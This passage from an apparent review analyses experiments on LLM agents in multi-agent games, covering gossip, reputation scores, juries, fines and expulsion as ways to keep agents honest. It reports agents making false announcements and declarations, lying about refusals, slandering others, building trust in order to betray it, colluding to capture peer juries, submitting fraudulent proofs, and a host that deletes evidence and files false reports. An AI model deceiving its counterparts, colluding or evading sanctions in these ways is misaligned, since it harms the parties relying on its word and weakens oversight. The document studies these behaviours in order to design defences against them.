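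These plans are generated text and may not reflect the process that produced the move, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The prompt may also have encouraged deception, because the agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would say, and was told that the others would not see the answer. The agent then saw its own plan before it announced and again before it moved, which could have made it more likely to carry out a lie it had written down.

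### When different models meet

In the other 108 conditions, one or two agents used a different model from the rest of the group. Some of these groups had very unequal payoffs in Diner's Dilemma. The figures are for a single agent that announced first:

| Single agent | Other four agents | Single agent's payoff | Others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
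| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps between Llama and the others appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues attribute them to how the models read announcements. In their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk and order the expensive dish whatever Llama says. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, did not protect the Llama agent, whose payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and to −0.10 among Claude agents.

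Llama's behaviour among its own copies casts some doubt on this explanation. Those agents ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one, so they were not simply following announcements. Llama may just tend to order the cheap dish. If the other four agents always chose the expensive one, the payoffs imply that the Llama agent ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds among Claude agents and three rounds in ten among GPT-5.2 agents. Its order matched a Claude agent's announcement 55% of the time, while Claude agents' orders matched its announcements 80% of the time. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the gap reversed, and Llama earned 4.38 while GPT-5.2 earned about 1.5.

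A higher payoff also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. In the El Farol Bar game, a Claude agent earned 7.40 per round while the four Llama agents playing with it earned almost nothing. But groups of only Llama agents also earned almost nothing because nearly all of them stayed at home, so the Claude agent was mostly using a bar that would otherwise have been empty.

How often a model made false announcements among its own copies did not predict how often it did so among other models. GPT-5.2 made false announcements in 97% of cases when all five diners used GPT-5.2, but in only 21–27% when it was alone among four Claude agents. Claude's rate rose from 27% among its own copies to 44–58% when it was alone among GPT-5.2 agents. Developers who test an agent only against copies of itself could therefore badly misjudge how honest it will be with other companies' agents. Requiring agents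 to mark each statement about the future as either a commitment or a current intention would also help, because a buyer's agent would then know whether it can rely on "we will reserve March production". Shi and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether explicit instructions about what announcements mean would remove the gaps between announcements and actions.

### Forty rounds and a record of broken declarations

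Ten rounds may be too few for honesty to develop. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) ran a longer game of up to 40 rounds with 20 agents, all using GPT-5-mini. The agents built up industry and armies, drew on a shared natural resource and could attack their neighbours in a network. Each round, they declared whether they would attack in the next one, and whom.

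Agents' declarations were false 44% of the time even when the prompt did not explicitly allow lying, and 65% of the time when it did. Most false declarations were threats that agents did not carry out or attacks on a different target from the one they had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2% of cases. Some of the other false declarations may have been honest plans that changed, since a full round passed between declaration and action. The agents wrote no private plans that researchers could use to check this.

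In some runs, the software also showed agents a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been. Broken promises of peace became even rarer, but the overall rate of false declarations stayed about the same. One possible reason is that a neighbour loses little when a threatened attack never comes, so a reputation for empty threats may hurt an agent much less than a reputation for breaking the peace. With the summary, groups also managed the shared resource better. The share left at the end rose from 40% to 54% when agents had no permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% when they did.

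## Experiments with AI agents: gossip and reputation scores

In most of the repeated games so far, agents saw for themselves whenever another agent didn't do what it had announced. On an open network, a buyer's agent will often have to judge a supplier it has never dealt with, using other agents' messages or a reputation score. Researchers have tested both sources of information with LLM agents, mostly in groups of 10 to 20, and have mainly measured cooperation. A few studies checked whether agents told the truth about their own plans, conduct or answers. None directly checked whether agents told the truth about each other, and the closest any came was to compare the tone of a message with the conduct it described.

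### Gossip among strangers

Zhu and colleagues showed in theory that public gossip can support cooperation, and they also tested the idea with eight language models. In each encounter, one agent (the actor) makes a decision and another (the witness) sees it. The other agents (the audience) learn about the decision only from the witness's message. In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness. The recipient chooses one of five tones (praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or harsh criticism) and writes a message of under 150 words. The message stays in a public log, which donors can read before they decide whether to help.

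A donor who helped lost 1, and the recipient gained 5. No two agents met twice, and the prompt said that the game would continue indefinitely. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs for each model. In the last two columns, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 instead of a written message.

| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
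|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% |

Zhu and colleagues classify the last four as reasoning models. Without gossip, these four never helped, which is the best policy for a selfish agent in that game. With gossip, all eight models helped much more often, although the results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied widely between runs.

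The reasoning models also responded to changes in incentives. If the prompt specified when the game would end, they mostly refused to help even when agents could gossip, as the theory predicts. In games with no fixed end, they generally helped more when the prompt gave future payoffs more weight. Some of the other models helped even when they could not benefit from it. So the prospect of losing a good reputation can influence at least some LLM agents directly, without an owner retraining or replacing them.

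However, the prompts made that prospect obvious. They described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and told donors that the recipient would publish a permanent message about their choice. They also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Removing that explanation lowered average cooperation only slightly, from 86% to 83%, but the other instructions remained. An agent whose owner just tells it to win orders may think much less about its reputation.

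The incentive to help was also very strong. The discount factor was 0.99, so by the earlier formula, a clean record was worth almost 200 to a donor that could save only 1 by refusing. And each agent decided whether to help only four times in a run, which is too few decisions to show whether it would build trust in order to betray it later.

Most models praised donors that helped. When a donor refused, the reasoning models usually criticised it, while the others mostly commented neutrally. Agents occasionally praised a donor that had refused or criticised one that had helped, but recipients had no reason to mislead anyone. Human investors lied to rivals about twice as often as to teammates, and the experiment with LLM agents does not show whether agents working for rival buyers would do the same.

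The last two columns of the table show that helping depended heavily on a shared understanding of the signal. The o4-mini agents helped 20% of the time when the prompt did not explain what 0 and 1 meant, and 99% of the time when it defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning. One o4-mini donor that had no explanation refused to help because it reasoned that an undefined signal could not earn it any future help.

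With agreed signals instead of written gossip, four models helped 13 to 33 percentage points less often, while the other four did at least as well. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the signals cannot fully replace written gossip, but each of the four drops is only about as large as its standard error. A simple score with a published meaning may therefore work nearly as well as written gossip when agents only choose between helping and refusing. Claims are harder to judge, and a written report could explain whether a supplier's false claim was a lie or the result of a faulty gauge.

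### When some agents lie

Zhu and colleagues then added two attackers that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. The ordinary agents compared public messages with their own experience and gave less weight to messages that contradicted it.

These attackers were fairly easy to identify because every agent they refused could report them. A slanderer that treats its own customers well would be harder to identify. The comparison also covers only average earnings, so some innocent agents may have lost help because of the slander.

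In another version, donors could publish their own account of what they had done, and recipients reported on them as before. This version tested truthfulness directly, because the researchers knew whether each donor had helped.

| Model | Helped, recipient's message only | Helped, donor also gave an account | Donors' accounts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
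| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

When donors could give their own accounts, average cooperation fell from 86% to 58%, mostly because Kimi, LLaMA and Qwen agents helped far less. Seven of the eight models still helped more than they had without any gossip. One Qwen donor refused to help but claimed it had. It expected the recipient to report the refusal truthfully, but reasoned that later readers might not know whom to believe. If accused agents can freely answer back, a true accusation may deter them less.

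The honesty rates in the last column partly reflect how often donors helped, since a donor that has helped has no reason to hide it. Admitting a refusal is a harder test of honesty. If every donor that helped said so, the figures imply that Gemini agents admitted about two thirds of their refusals, DeepSeek Chat agents just over half, Kimi and Qwen agents about a third, and LLaMA and GPT-4o Mini agents almost none. GPT-4o Mini's 91% therefore comes almost entirely from its willingness to help. DeepSeek Reasoner was always truthful, but it never refused, so its rate doesn't show whether it would admit a refusal.

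Giving false accounts did not benefit the agents. Qwen agents all refused one another and earned nothing. However, the runs were short and the models did not learn from one run to the next, so the experiment cannot show whether such losses would eventually discourage lying.

Bhandary and colleagues came closer to testing a reputation for honesty, because the record in their war game showed how often each neighbour had done what it declared. The record made broken promises of peace rarer, but agents seldom broke such promises anyway, and the overall rate of false declarations stayed about the same. The researchers checked roughly 18,700 declarations, and most of the false ones were bluffs (threats that agents did not carry out) or diversions (attacks on a target other than the one named). Permission to lie doubled the share of diversions, from 17% to 34% of all declarations. The overall rate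 might have stayed the same partly because neighbours did not mind empty threats, but that is probably not the whole explanation, since a diversion can leave the real target unprepared.

Another possible explanation is that lying was too common for a bad record to stand out. About half of all declarations were false, so most neighbours must have had poor records. Similarly, in Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's model of secret cheating, a good reputation loses its value when most agents already cheat. The game also had no dedicated penalty for lying. An agent that distrusted a neighbour could ignore its declarations or attack it, but attacks hardly changed when the record was available.

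The groups still did better with the record. The average share of agents that survived rose from 26% to 32% without permission to lie, and from 40% to 47% with it. The shared resource ran out, which meant that everyone lost, in 13% of runs without the record and in none with it. Agents' declarations were no more truthful overall, but someone who measured only survival or resource use would have judged this reputation system a success.

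In another test, the researchers told agents how much of the shared resource remained. The rate of false declarations stayed between 65% and 70%, but bluffs became more common and diversions less common. All these results come from one model, and other models may respond differently to a record of their honesty.

### How agents use a record

A reputation system could work because agents warn one another or because they remember their own dealings. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. In their system, RepuNet, each agent keeps a written opinion of the agents it has met or heard about, with a score from −1 to 1. Each agent also records how others probably see it. After each meeting, it decides whether to keep the other agent as a possible future partner, and it can pass on gossip.

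Twenty GPT-4o mini agents used RepuNet, a system that includes stored reputations and gossip, in three settings: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme and an investment game. Over the last five rounds, they cooperated 85–98% of the time with the full system and 9–19% without it. Removing only the gossip lowered cooperation by 2 to 4 percentage points, while removing only the stored reputations lowered it to 26–46%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from agents' records of their own dealings. Such records are little help to a buyer meeting a supplier for the first time.

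In the energy-saving scheme, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so agents rarely warned each other about anyone. This may be one reason gossip added so little. If agents in a market also prefer to praise, buyers may learn about a bad supplier only by noticing that nobody recommends it.

The investment game comes closest to testing whether agents make honest promises. A trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds, an investor decides whether to accept, and the trustee then either keeps to that division or doesn't. The success rate was 98% with RepuNet and 17% without it, but this rate may reflect how often investors accepted offers as well as how often trustees kept their promises.

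Zhu and colleagues criticise this design because the researchers had instructed some of the agents to care about the group's welfare. The comparison groups apparently included such agents too, and cooperation still collapsed there, so these agents alone cannot explain the improvement. But they may have provided the early cooperation that reputation then preserved, and a market of purely self-interested agents might never develop it. RepuNet also repeatedly prompted agents to consider how others saw them, which may have changed their behaviour even apart from the risk of losing partners.

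*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways of encouraging cooperation. Its agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and each was told to maximise its own points. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price wins a bonus at the other's expense. A score of 0 means the group earned what it would if everyone acted selfishly, and 1 means it earned what it would if everyone cooperated.

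| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One game, no mechanism | 0.07 |
| New partners, with records of the partner and its earlier partners | 0.23 |
| New partners, with the partner's record only | 0.32 |
| Same partners each round | 0.59 |
| Agents can let a mediator choose for them | 0.70 |
| Agents can agree on binding payments | 0.80 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among perfectly rational agents, though the simpler record can do so only under a weaker definition of equilibrium. The software supplied the records, so they were always accurate and nobody could lie in them. Even so, the records worked much less well than repeated dealings with the same partner.

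Adding the histories of earlier partners did not help. A rule such as Simple Standing needs this information to tell a selfish refusal from a justified one, but agents that had it scored slightly lower, a difference well within the margin of error. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation also fell when agents could see more past rounds. It fell too when another round was more likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may have difficulty using long histories.

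The agents punished defection but did little to reward cooperation. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. This comparison is not entirely fair, because partners lacked a record only in the first round, when some models may have been more willing to cooperate with anyone. If the same pattern held in a market, however, even a supplier with a good reputation could gain by starting again under a new name.

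The models' explanations fit this pattern. In decisions involving reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players 58% of the time but did not mention reciprocity. They occasionally mentioned reciprocity when agents kept the same partners.

Several differences could explain why Zhu and colleagues found so much more cooperation. In their main tests, agents received messages with a clear judgement rather than only a history, and the prompt stressed that every choice would become public. Their agents also interacted with copies of the same model, whereas Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models. Shi and colleagues found that a model's honesty with its own copies poorly predicted its honesty with other models, and the same may be true of its response to reputation.

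Binding payments worked best here, and a buyer could use one to claim a refund if a part is too wide. But a contract can tie a payment only to something the parties can later verify, so the supplier could still invent its carbon figures.

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, found about 95% cooperation among 15 simpler learning programs that had reputations, and almost none among those without. But the researchers rewarded the programs directly for having a good reputation and made them share their opinions truthfully, so the experiment did not test false reports.

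### Giving reliable agents more weight

A reputation can protect buyers even if it doesn't deter lying, because buyers can give less weight to agents that have been wrong before. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MiniRep*, using questions with known answers. Ten agents answered each question, and software combined their answers into one. Up to three of the agents were attackers trying to make the combined answer wrong.

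One of their examples is to find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Completing the squares gives (x − 3)² + (y + 1)² = 19, so the centre is (3, −1). Suppose seven agents give this answer, while three attackers with excellent records all answer (3, 1). If the attackers' combined reputation exceeds that of the other seven, a vote weighted by reputation gives the wrong answer, but a simple majority vote gives the right one.

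MiniRep therefore checks the current answer as well as the agent's record:

1. It scores each answer by how well it agrees with the others and by the judgement of a small language model, without access to the correct answer.
2. It adjusts each agent's historical weight up or down according to that score and any signs of manipulation.
3. It limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, then combines the answers of the seven agents it selects.
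4. It updates the agents' records for the next question.

The researchers compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including majority voting and four existing reputation systems. They used 100 tasks of each type and tried different mixtures of strong and weak models. The table compares MiniRep with the best other method in each case.

| Task and measure | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attack | MiniRep, attack |
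|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct answers | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming, correct solutions | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Emotion labels, exact match | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Emotion labels, partial credit | 36.4% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 33.9% |

MiniRep did clearly better only in mathematics. Its lead there was 7.5 percentage points without an attack and 7.6 with one, so the lead seems to come mostly from choosing better answers in general rather than from resisting attackers. Without an attack, ordinary majority voting was the second-best method in mathematics, ahead of all four existing reputation systems. Relying on past accuracy alone was therefore no better than counting every agent equally unless some agents were hostile.

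Some attackers answered honestly until they had built up a good record, then gave wrong answers. In the eight reported tests of this attack on programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best other method in five, tied in two and lost in one. Its winning margins were one to three tasks out of 100. Checking the current answer may help against this kind of betrayal, but the evidence is weak.

The test measures accuracy, not honesty, so an honest agent that often makes mistakes loses influence just as an attacker does. That suits a reader who only wants the right answer, but punishing agents for low scores would be unfair. The attackers also followed fixed scripts regardless of their scores, so the experiment cannot show whether the prospect of losing influence would have kept them honest.

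MiniRep's method also works much better for questions that many agents can answer independently. Ten agents can all attempt the same mathematics problem, but usually only the supplier has the records behind its carbon figures, so there are no independent answers to compare. Even where many agents can answer, MiniRep needs data on which of them run on the same model, which Zhang and colleagues expect a registry to provide. But a supplier might register ten copies of one agent falsely to pass them off as independent witnesses.

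## Experiments with AI agents: reports, juries and sanctions

With a reputation score, each agent decides for itself how to treat a partner with a bad record. In other experiments, LLM agents could take points away from one another, report offenders to have them fined, or vote to expel them. Most of these experiments measured cooperation or harmful acts, and only two dealt with deception.

### Paying to punish

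In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early test of costly punishment. Twelve copies of one model played a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents went on to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. In one version, a donor could also spend points to destroy twice as many of the recipient's points.

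Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became richer with this option than without it. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups became much poorer, and GPT-4o groups barely changed. The Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, the GPT-4o agents in 1.7%, and the Claude agents in 0.06%. The design implies about 7,200 encounters per model, so the Claude agents punished about four times in total. If punishment helped them, it must have worked almost entirely as a threat, and the prompt mentioned that threat.

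Chance could also explain the improvement, because Vallinder and Hughes ran only five simulations of each kind. Without punishment, two of the five Claude groups never developed cooperation. Those two had the least generous first generations, giving 44% and 47% of their points, compared with 50–54% in the other three. They might therefore have developed cooperation without punishment if their opening strategies had been slightly more generous.

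Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents decide whether to live under sanctions at all. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between two groups, then decided how much of 20 tokens to put into their group's fund, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. In one of the groups, a member could also pay 1 token to give another member 1 or to take 3 away. The software changed the agents' names every round, which ruled out personal reputations and revenge. The table compares some of the models with people who had played a similar game:

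| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

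All the models used rewards more than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. A reward only moved a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroyed four tokens. The GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama agents never free rode, so their groups give little evidence about whether a penalty would have stopped a free rider. The o1-mini agents contributed almost nothing 69% of the time, and they mostly chose the group where nobody could punish them. If a marketplace makes its sanctions optional, dishonest suppliers could avoid them in the same way.

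These models are now old. Other studies have examined the size of the penalty and alternatives to it. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents followed assigned strategies for cooperating and punishing. When the language model chose the size of the penalty, uncooperative agents took over by the second iteration. Larger penalties set by the researchers led to cooperation instead.

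Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, summarise two other results. In *Law in Silico*, agents making single decisions committed fewer simulated crimes when they believed punishment was more severe. In a marketplace of 18 agents, Ng and Shen found that a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than both costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. Such a guarantee could protect a buyer whose parts never arrive, but not one deceived by a claim that nobody can check.

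### Juries that expel frauds

Google DeepMind's *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on December 4, 2026, comes closer to testing honesty. In its simulations, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures and built a shared library of proofs. The conjectures were written in Lean 4, a language that lets software check whether a proof is valid. A fraudulent proof amounts to a false claim to have solved a problem.

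According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions, mostly with two versions of Gemini 4. Without governance mechanisms, 44–50% of proofs were fraudulent. With them, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof tested, expelled every offender and sanctioned no honest agent. The agents monitored one another without being specifically told to, so these groups did not need to punish agents for failing to punish others. Checking a formal proof probably takes little effort, which would make it easier to find agents who volunteer to do it.

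These results show that agents can find frauds and remove those responsible. They are weaker evidence that the prospect of expulsion made any agent more honest, since an agent that always cheats could also be expelled. The jury also had unusually good evidence, because it could have software check a proof. Deciding whether a supplier knew its gauge was faulty would be much harder.

The system failed when many agents colluded. EconoTimes reports that a dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over the juries of peers and use them to expel honest agents. A simple calculation shows why the coalition's share matters so much. Suppose a marketplace picks five jurors at random from a large population and decides by majority. If 30% of the agents collude, the chance that at least three of the five jurors belong to the coalition is

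10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.16.

The coalition therefore controls 16% of juries. With half the agents colluding, it controls half of them. A larger jury gives better protection against a minority, but it also gives a majority more control:

| Jurors | 30% collude | 40% collude | 50% collude | 60% collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 32% | 50% | 68% |
| 11 | 8% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
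| 21 | 3% | 17% | 50% | 83% |

Even a 16% chance of a jury that sides with the coalition is dangerous if failed accusations carry no penalty. The coalition can keep accusing honest agents until it gets such a jury, and each expulsion increases its share of the remaining agents. If 30 of 100 agents collude, they make up half of the population after expelling 40 honest agents.

Requiring a unanimous verdict would protect the innocent much better, because a coalition of 30% would fill all five seats only 0.2% of the time. But a single colluding juror could then block a guilty ally's conviction, and 83% of juries would include at least one.

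Expelling agents that make false accusations may work better. If juries decide by majority and the coalition makes up 30% of agents, honest jurors control 84% of juries, so the coalition would lose about five members for every honest agent it removed. At 50%, it would lose one member for every honest agent removed, and above 50% it would lose fewer members than it removed honest agents. But jurors would need to distinguish malicious accusations from mistaken ones, or honest agents would stop reporting. This is easier with formal proofs than with most claims about products.

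These percentages assume that honest jurors never make mistakes. If each independently reached the wrong verdict 10% of the time, a 30% coalition would get its way in 27% of cases instead of 16%. Jurors with similar training may also make the same errors. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which eight models from different developers reviewed scientific papers. Together, they agreed with independent human ratings only about as well as two or three human reviewers would. Reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to the human ones. A marketplace should therefore collect jurors' votes before they see each other's opinions, and it should not count eight AI jurors as eight independent judges.

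In the DeepMind simulations, independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better than ordinary juries of peers. Such juries can make a coalition's size less important, because colluders do not get seats just by being numerous. This is very important on an open network, where one company could supply half the agents through a Sybil attack. But these juries depend on the honesty of the company that appoints the jurors.

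### Whether agents will vote to expel

Agents also have to be willing to expel a member. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied agents that shared a fishery and could propose, test and vote on their own laws. When there was too little food for everyone, agents readily drafted laws that removed members but often voted those laws down. The same exile law passed 8% of the time when a preview immediately named the victim, and 55% of the time when the removal waited for a future crisis.

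Those members faced exile because food was short, not because they had done anything wrong, and agents may be less reluctant to expel a proven fraud. The result still suggests that a marketplace should get its members to agree on the penalty for lying before anyone is accused, because they may be reluctant to impose it on a specific agent.

The social game Among Us tests expulsion when the evidence is disputed. A few players are secretly impostors, who win by eliminating the others. The rest, called the crew, try to finish tasks and identify the impostors. After a discussion, each player votes in private, and the player with the most votes is ejected. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) found that impostors won more often than the crew in 1,100 games between agents running on Llama 3.2. The crew did better in games with more ejections,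 while the amount of discussion made almost no difference.

The link between ejections and winning is partly built into the rules, because ejecting all the impostors is one way to win. It also does not show how accurate the votes were, since votes can remove innocent players too. The evidence on how impostors talked is more useful. They rarely lied outright and relied mostly on vague or hedged statements. All players became more deceptive under social pressure, but this did not reliably help them win.

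Vague statements, like omissions, are difficult to punish. If a jury may convict only for a demonstrably false statement, a supplier's agent can learn to write sentences such as "our parts generally perform well in testing". The marketplace would do better to require a direct answer to a specific question, such as whether the part passed the fatigue test.

### Proven reports and fines

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested fines rather than expulsion. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town in which an earlier population of Grok agents had turned violent. Ten Grok agents lived there for two or three simulated days, taking one turn per hour. They could work, talk, vote, move around and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran 79 simulations in four studies.

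Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report led to an immediate penalty. In one version, the software used a signed record of every action to prove reports. In the other, it counted reports as proven at the same rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action, for example 49% for intimidation and 21% for theft.

At first, agents could report crimes only at the police station, and they reported few. When they could report from anywhere, the software proved 92% of reports with the signed record and 42% without it. These percentages come mostly from the design, so they do not measure how well AI witnesses observe or testify. The record always confirmed a real crime, and the 42% reflects police statistics that the researchers put in.

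Sanctions rarely stopped agents from offending again. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the same agent committed another crime, with a median delay of one hour, or a single turn. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a simulation, when there was little time left to reoffend.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one agent, Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile, part of the instructions it received, told it to "manufacture productive conflict" through "physical confrontations". In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict and not as a cost. A fine could hardly discourage an agent whose instructions made conflict the goal. The other nine agents had different profiles and rarely committed crimes, so it is worth separating their results from Anchor's:

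| Enforcement | Where agents could report | Anchor's crimes per day | Other nine agents' crimes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Police station | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| Penalties, police proof rates | Police station | 16.6 | 1.2 |
| Penalties, signed record | Police station | 16.7 | 0.6 |
| Penalties, police proof rates | Anywhere | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Penalties, signed record | Anywhere | 10.7 | 1.1 |

With the signed record, the other nine committed fewer crimes than they did without enforcement, whichever reporting rule applied. With police proof rates, their crimes fell only when agents had to report at the station. Deterrence doesn't easily explain this, because easier reporting should have made punishment more likely. Each row covers only five simulations, and the results varied a lot between them.

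If the signed record did deter the other nine, the announcement in their prompts may have mattered more than the penalties. Agents in those simulations read that a reported crime was always proven, while agents in the other version read only that it might be. With reporting limited to the station, the record led to only 11 sanctions in 15 simulated days, so most agents had little experience of punishment. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary what agents read about proof independently of whether reported crimes are actually proven. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) recommends such experiments because principles that work in human institutions may not work among AI agents.

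The penalties were also too small to deter an agent that understood them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an offender gained 80 points of influence from intimidation, which raised its pay for work, and lost 210 from a proven report. It would break even if 38% of its crimes led to a penalty. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected loss per crime was 69 points with the signed record and 34 with police proof rates. Both are less than the gain, so a self-interested agent would have continued. Larger fines or more reports might have restrained such an agent, but probably not Anchor, because removing the benefits of influence had not clearly reduced crime in an earlier comparison.

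Reporting was also risky. In each set of five simulations, offenders committed 15 to 33 further crimes against agents whose reports about them had been proven. Hyland-Wood and colleagues call this retribution, but some of it may be coincidence, because an agent that attacks its neighbours every day will sometimes attack one that has reported it.

The software prevented all crime when it blocked the four criminal actions before they took effect. In one study it blocked 37 attempts, 36 of them by Anchor. This approach works without reports, penalties or any change in the agents' intentions, but only if software can detect the forbidden action. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot determine whether a permitted message misleads its reader, and they did not measure lying.

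### A dishonest judge

In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them, the host, run the platform. When the host was honest, no crimes occurred. The researchers then programmed the host to cheat by letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting the evidence and filing false reports against other organisations' agents. Over five simulations, Anchor committed all 71 of the crimes by the host's agents. The host rejected all 42 complaints about them. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports and punished an innocent agent each time.

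With a shared record, the same cheating failed completely. An action took effect only if every organisation other than the actor's accepted it. A report counted as proven only if every organisation other than the accused's found the crime in its own copy of the record. One honest organisation among those judging was therefore enough to block a crime or a false conviction. Under this rule, two organisations that lied together could still convict an agent of the third, unless the third could demand to see the signed entry.

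As the researchers say, these outcomes follow from the rules and the scripted cheating. Two of them designed the protocol behind the shared record and all three designed its rule system, and the simulated agents could not attack either. The researchers expected the dishonest host's victims to stop complaining when complaints achieved nothing, but agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. No agent proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it. A marketplace therefore cannot rely on agents like these to notice that its judge is corrupt or to do anything about it, so the agents' owners would have to compare verdicts with their own records.

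### How a sanction can reach an LLM agent

Expulsion succeeded in the DeepMind simulations and fines failed in the CoordX town (the name Hyland-Wood and colleagues gave their simulation), partly because an expelled agent can do no more damage in the group, whatever its instructions say, while a fined agent stays and the fine helps only if the agent changes. Anchor committed 86% of the crimes when agents could report from anywhere, so expelling it early could have prevented most of them. Misconduct was also more likely to be caught in the DeepMind simulations, where the agents retracted every fraudulent proof tested. Most of Anchor's crimes went unpunished, so it kept what it had gained from them.

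On an open network, an expelled agent's owner may be able to register it again under another name. A marketplace could instead limit what the agent may do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that other agents reduce an offender's authority in proportion to a verified breach and restore it once the offender has put things right. For example, buyers could stop accepting a supplier's own test results and require an outside laboratory's. Like expulsion, this works even if the agent is indifferent to punishment, but it does less harm than expulsion to a supplier wrongly found guilty.

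A fine has to work through the agent's context, its training or its owner.

A penalty can affect an agent's next decision only if the context, the text the model reads before it acts, records the penalty and the agent's instructions give it a reason to avoid penalties. Both conditions held in Zhu and colleagues' experiments with gossip, and reasoning models adjusted their behaviour to how much they could expect to lose from a bad reputation. Anchor could read about its penalties, but its instructions favoured conflict. Small changes in wording can also affect decisions more than the stakes do. In Rehm's fishery, a single sentence of framing raised the rate at which agents agreed to remove themselves from 2.5% to 91%.

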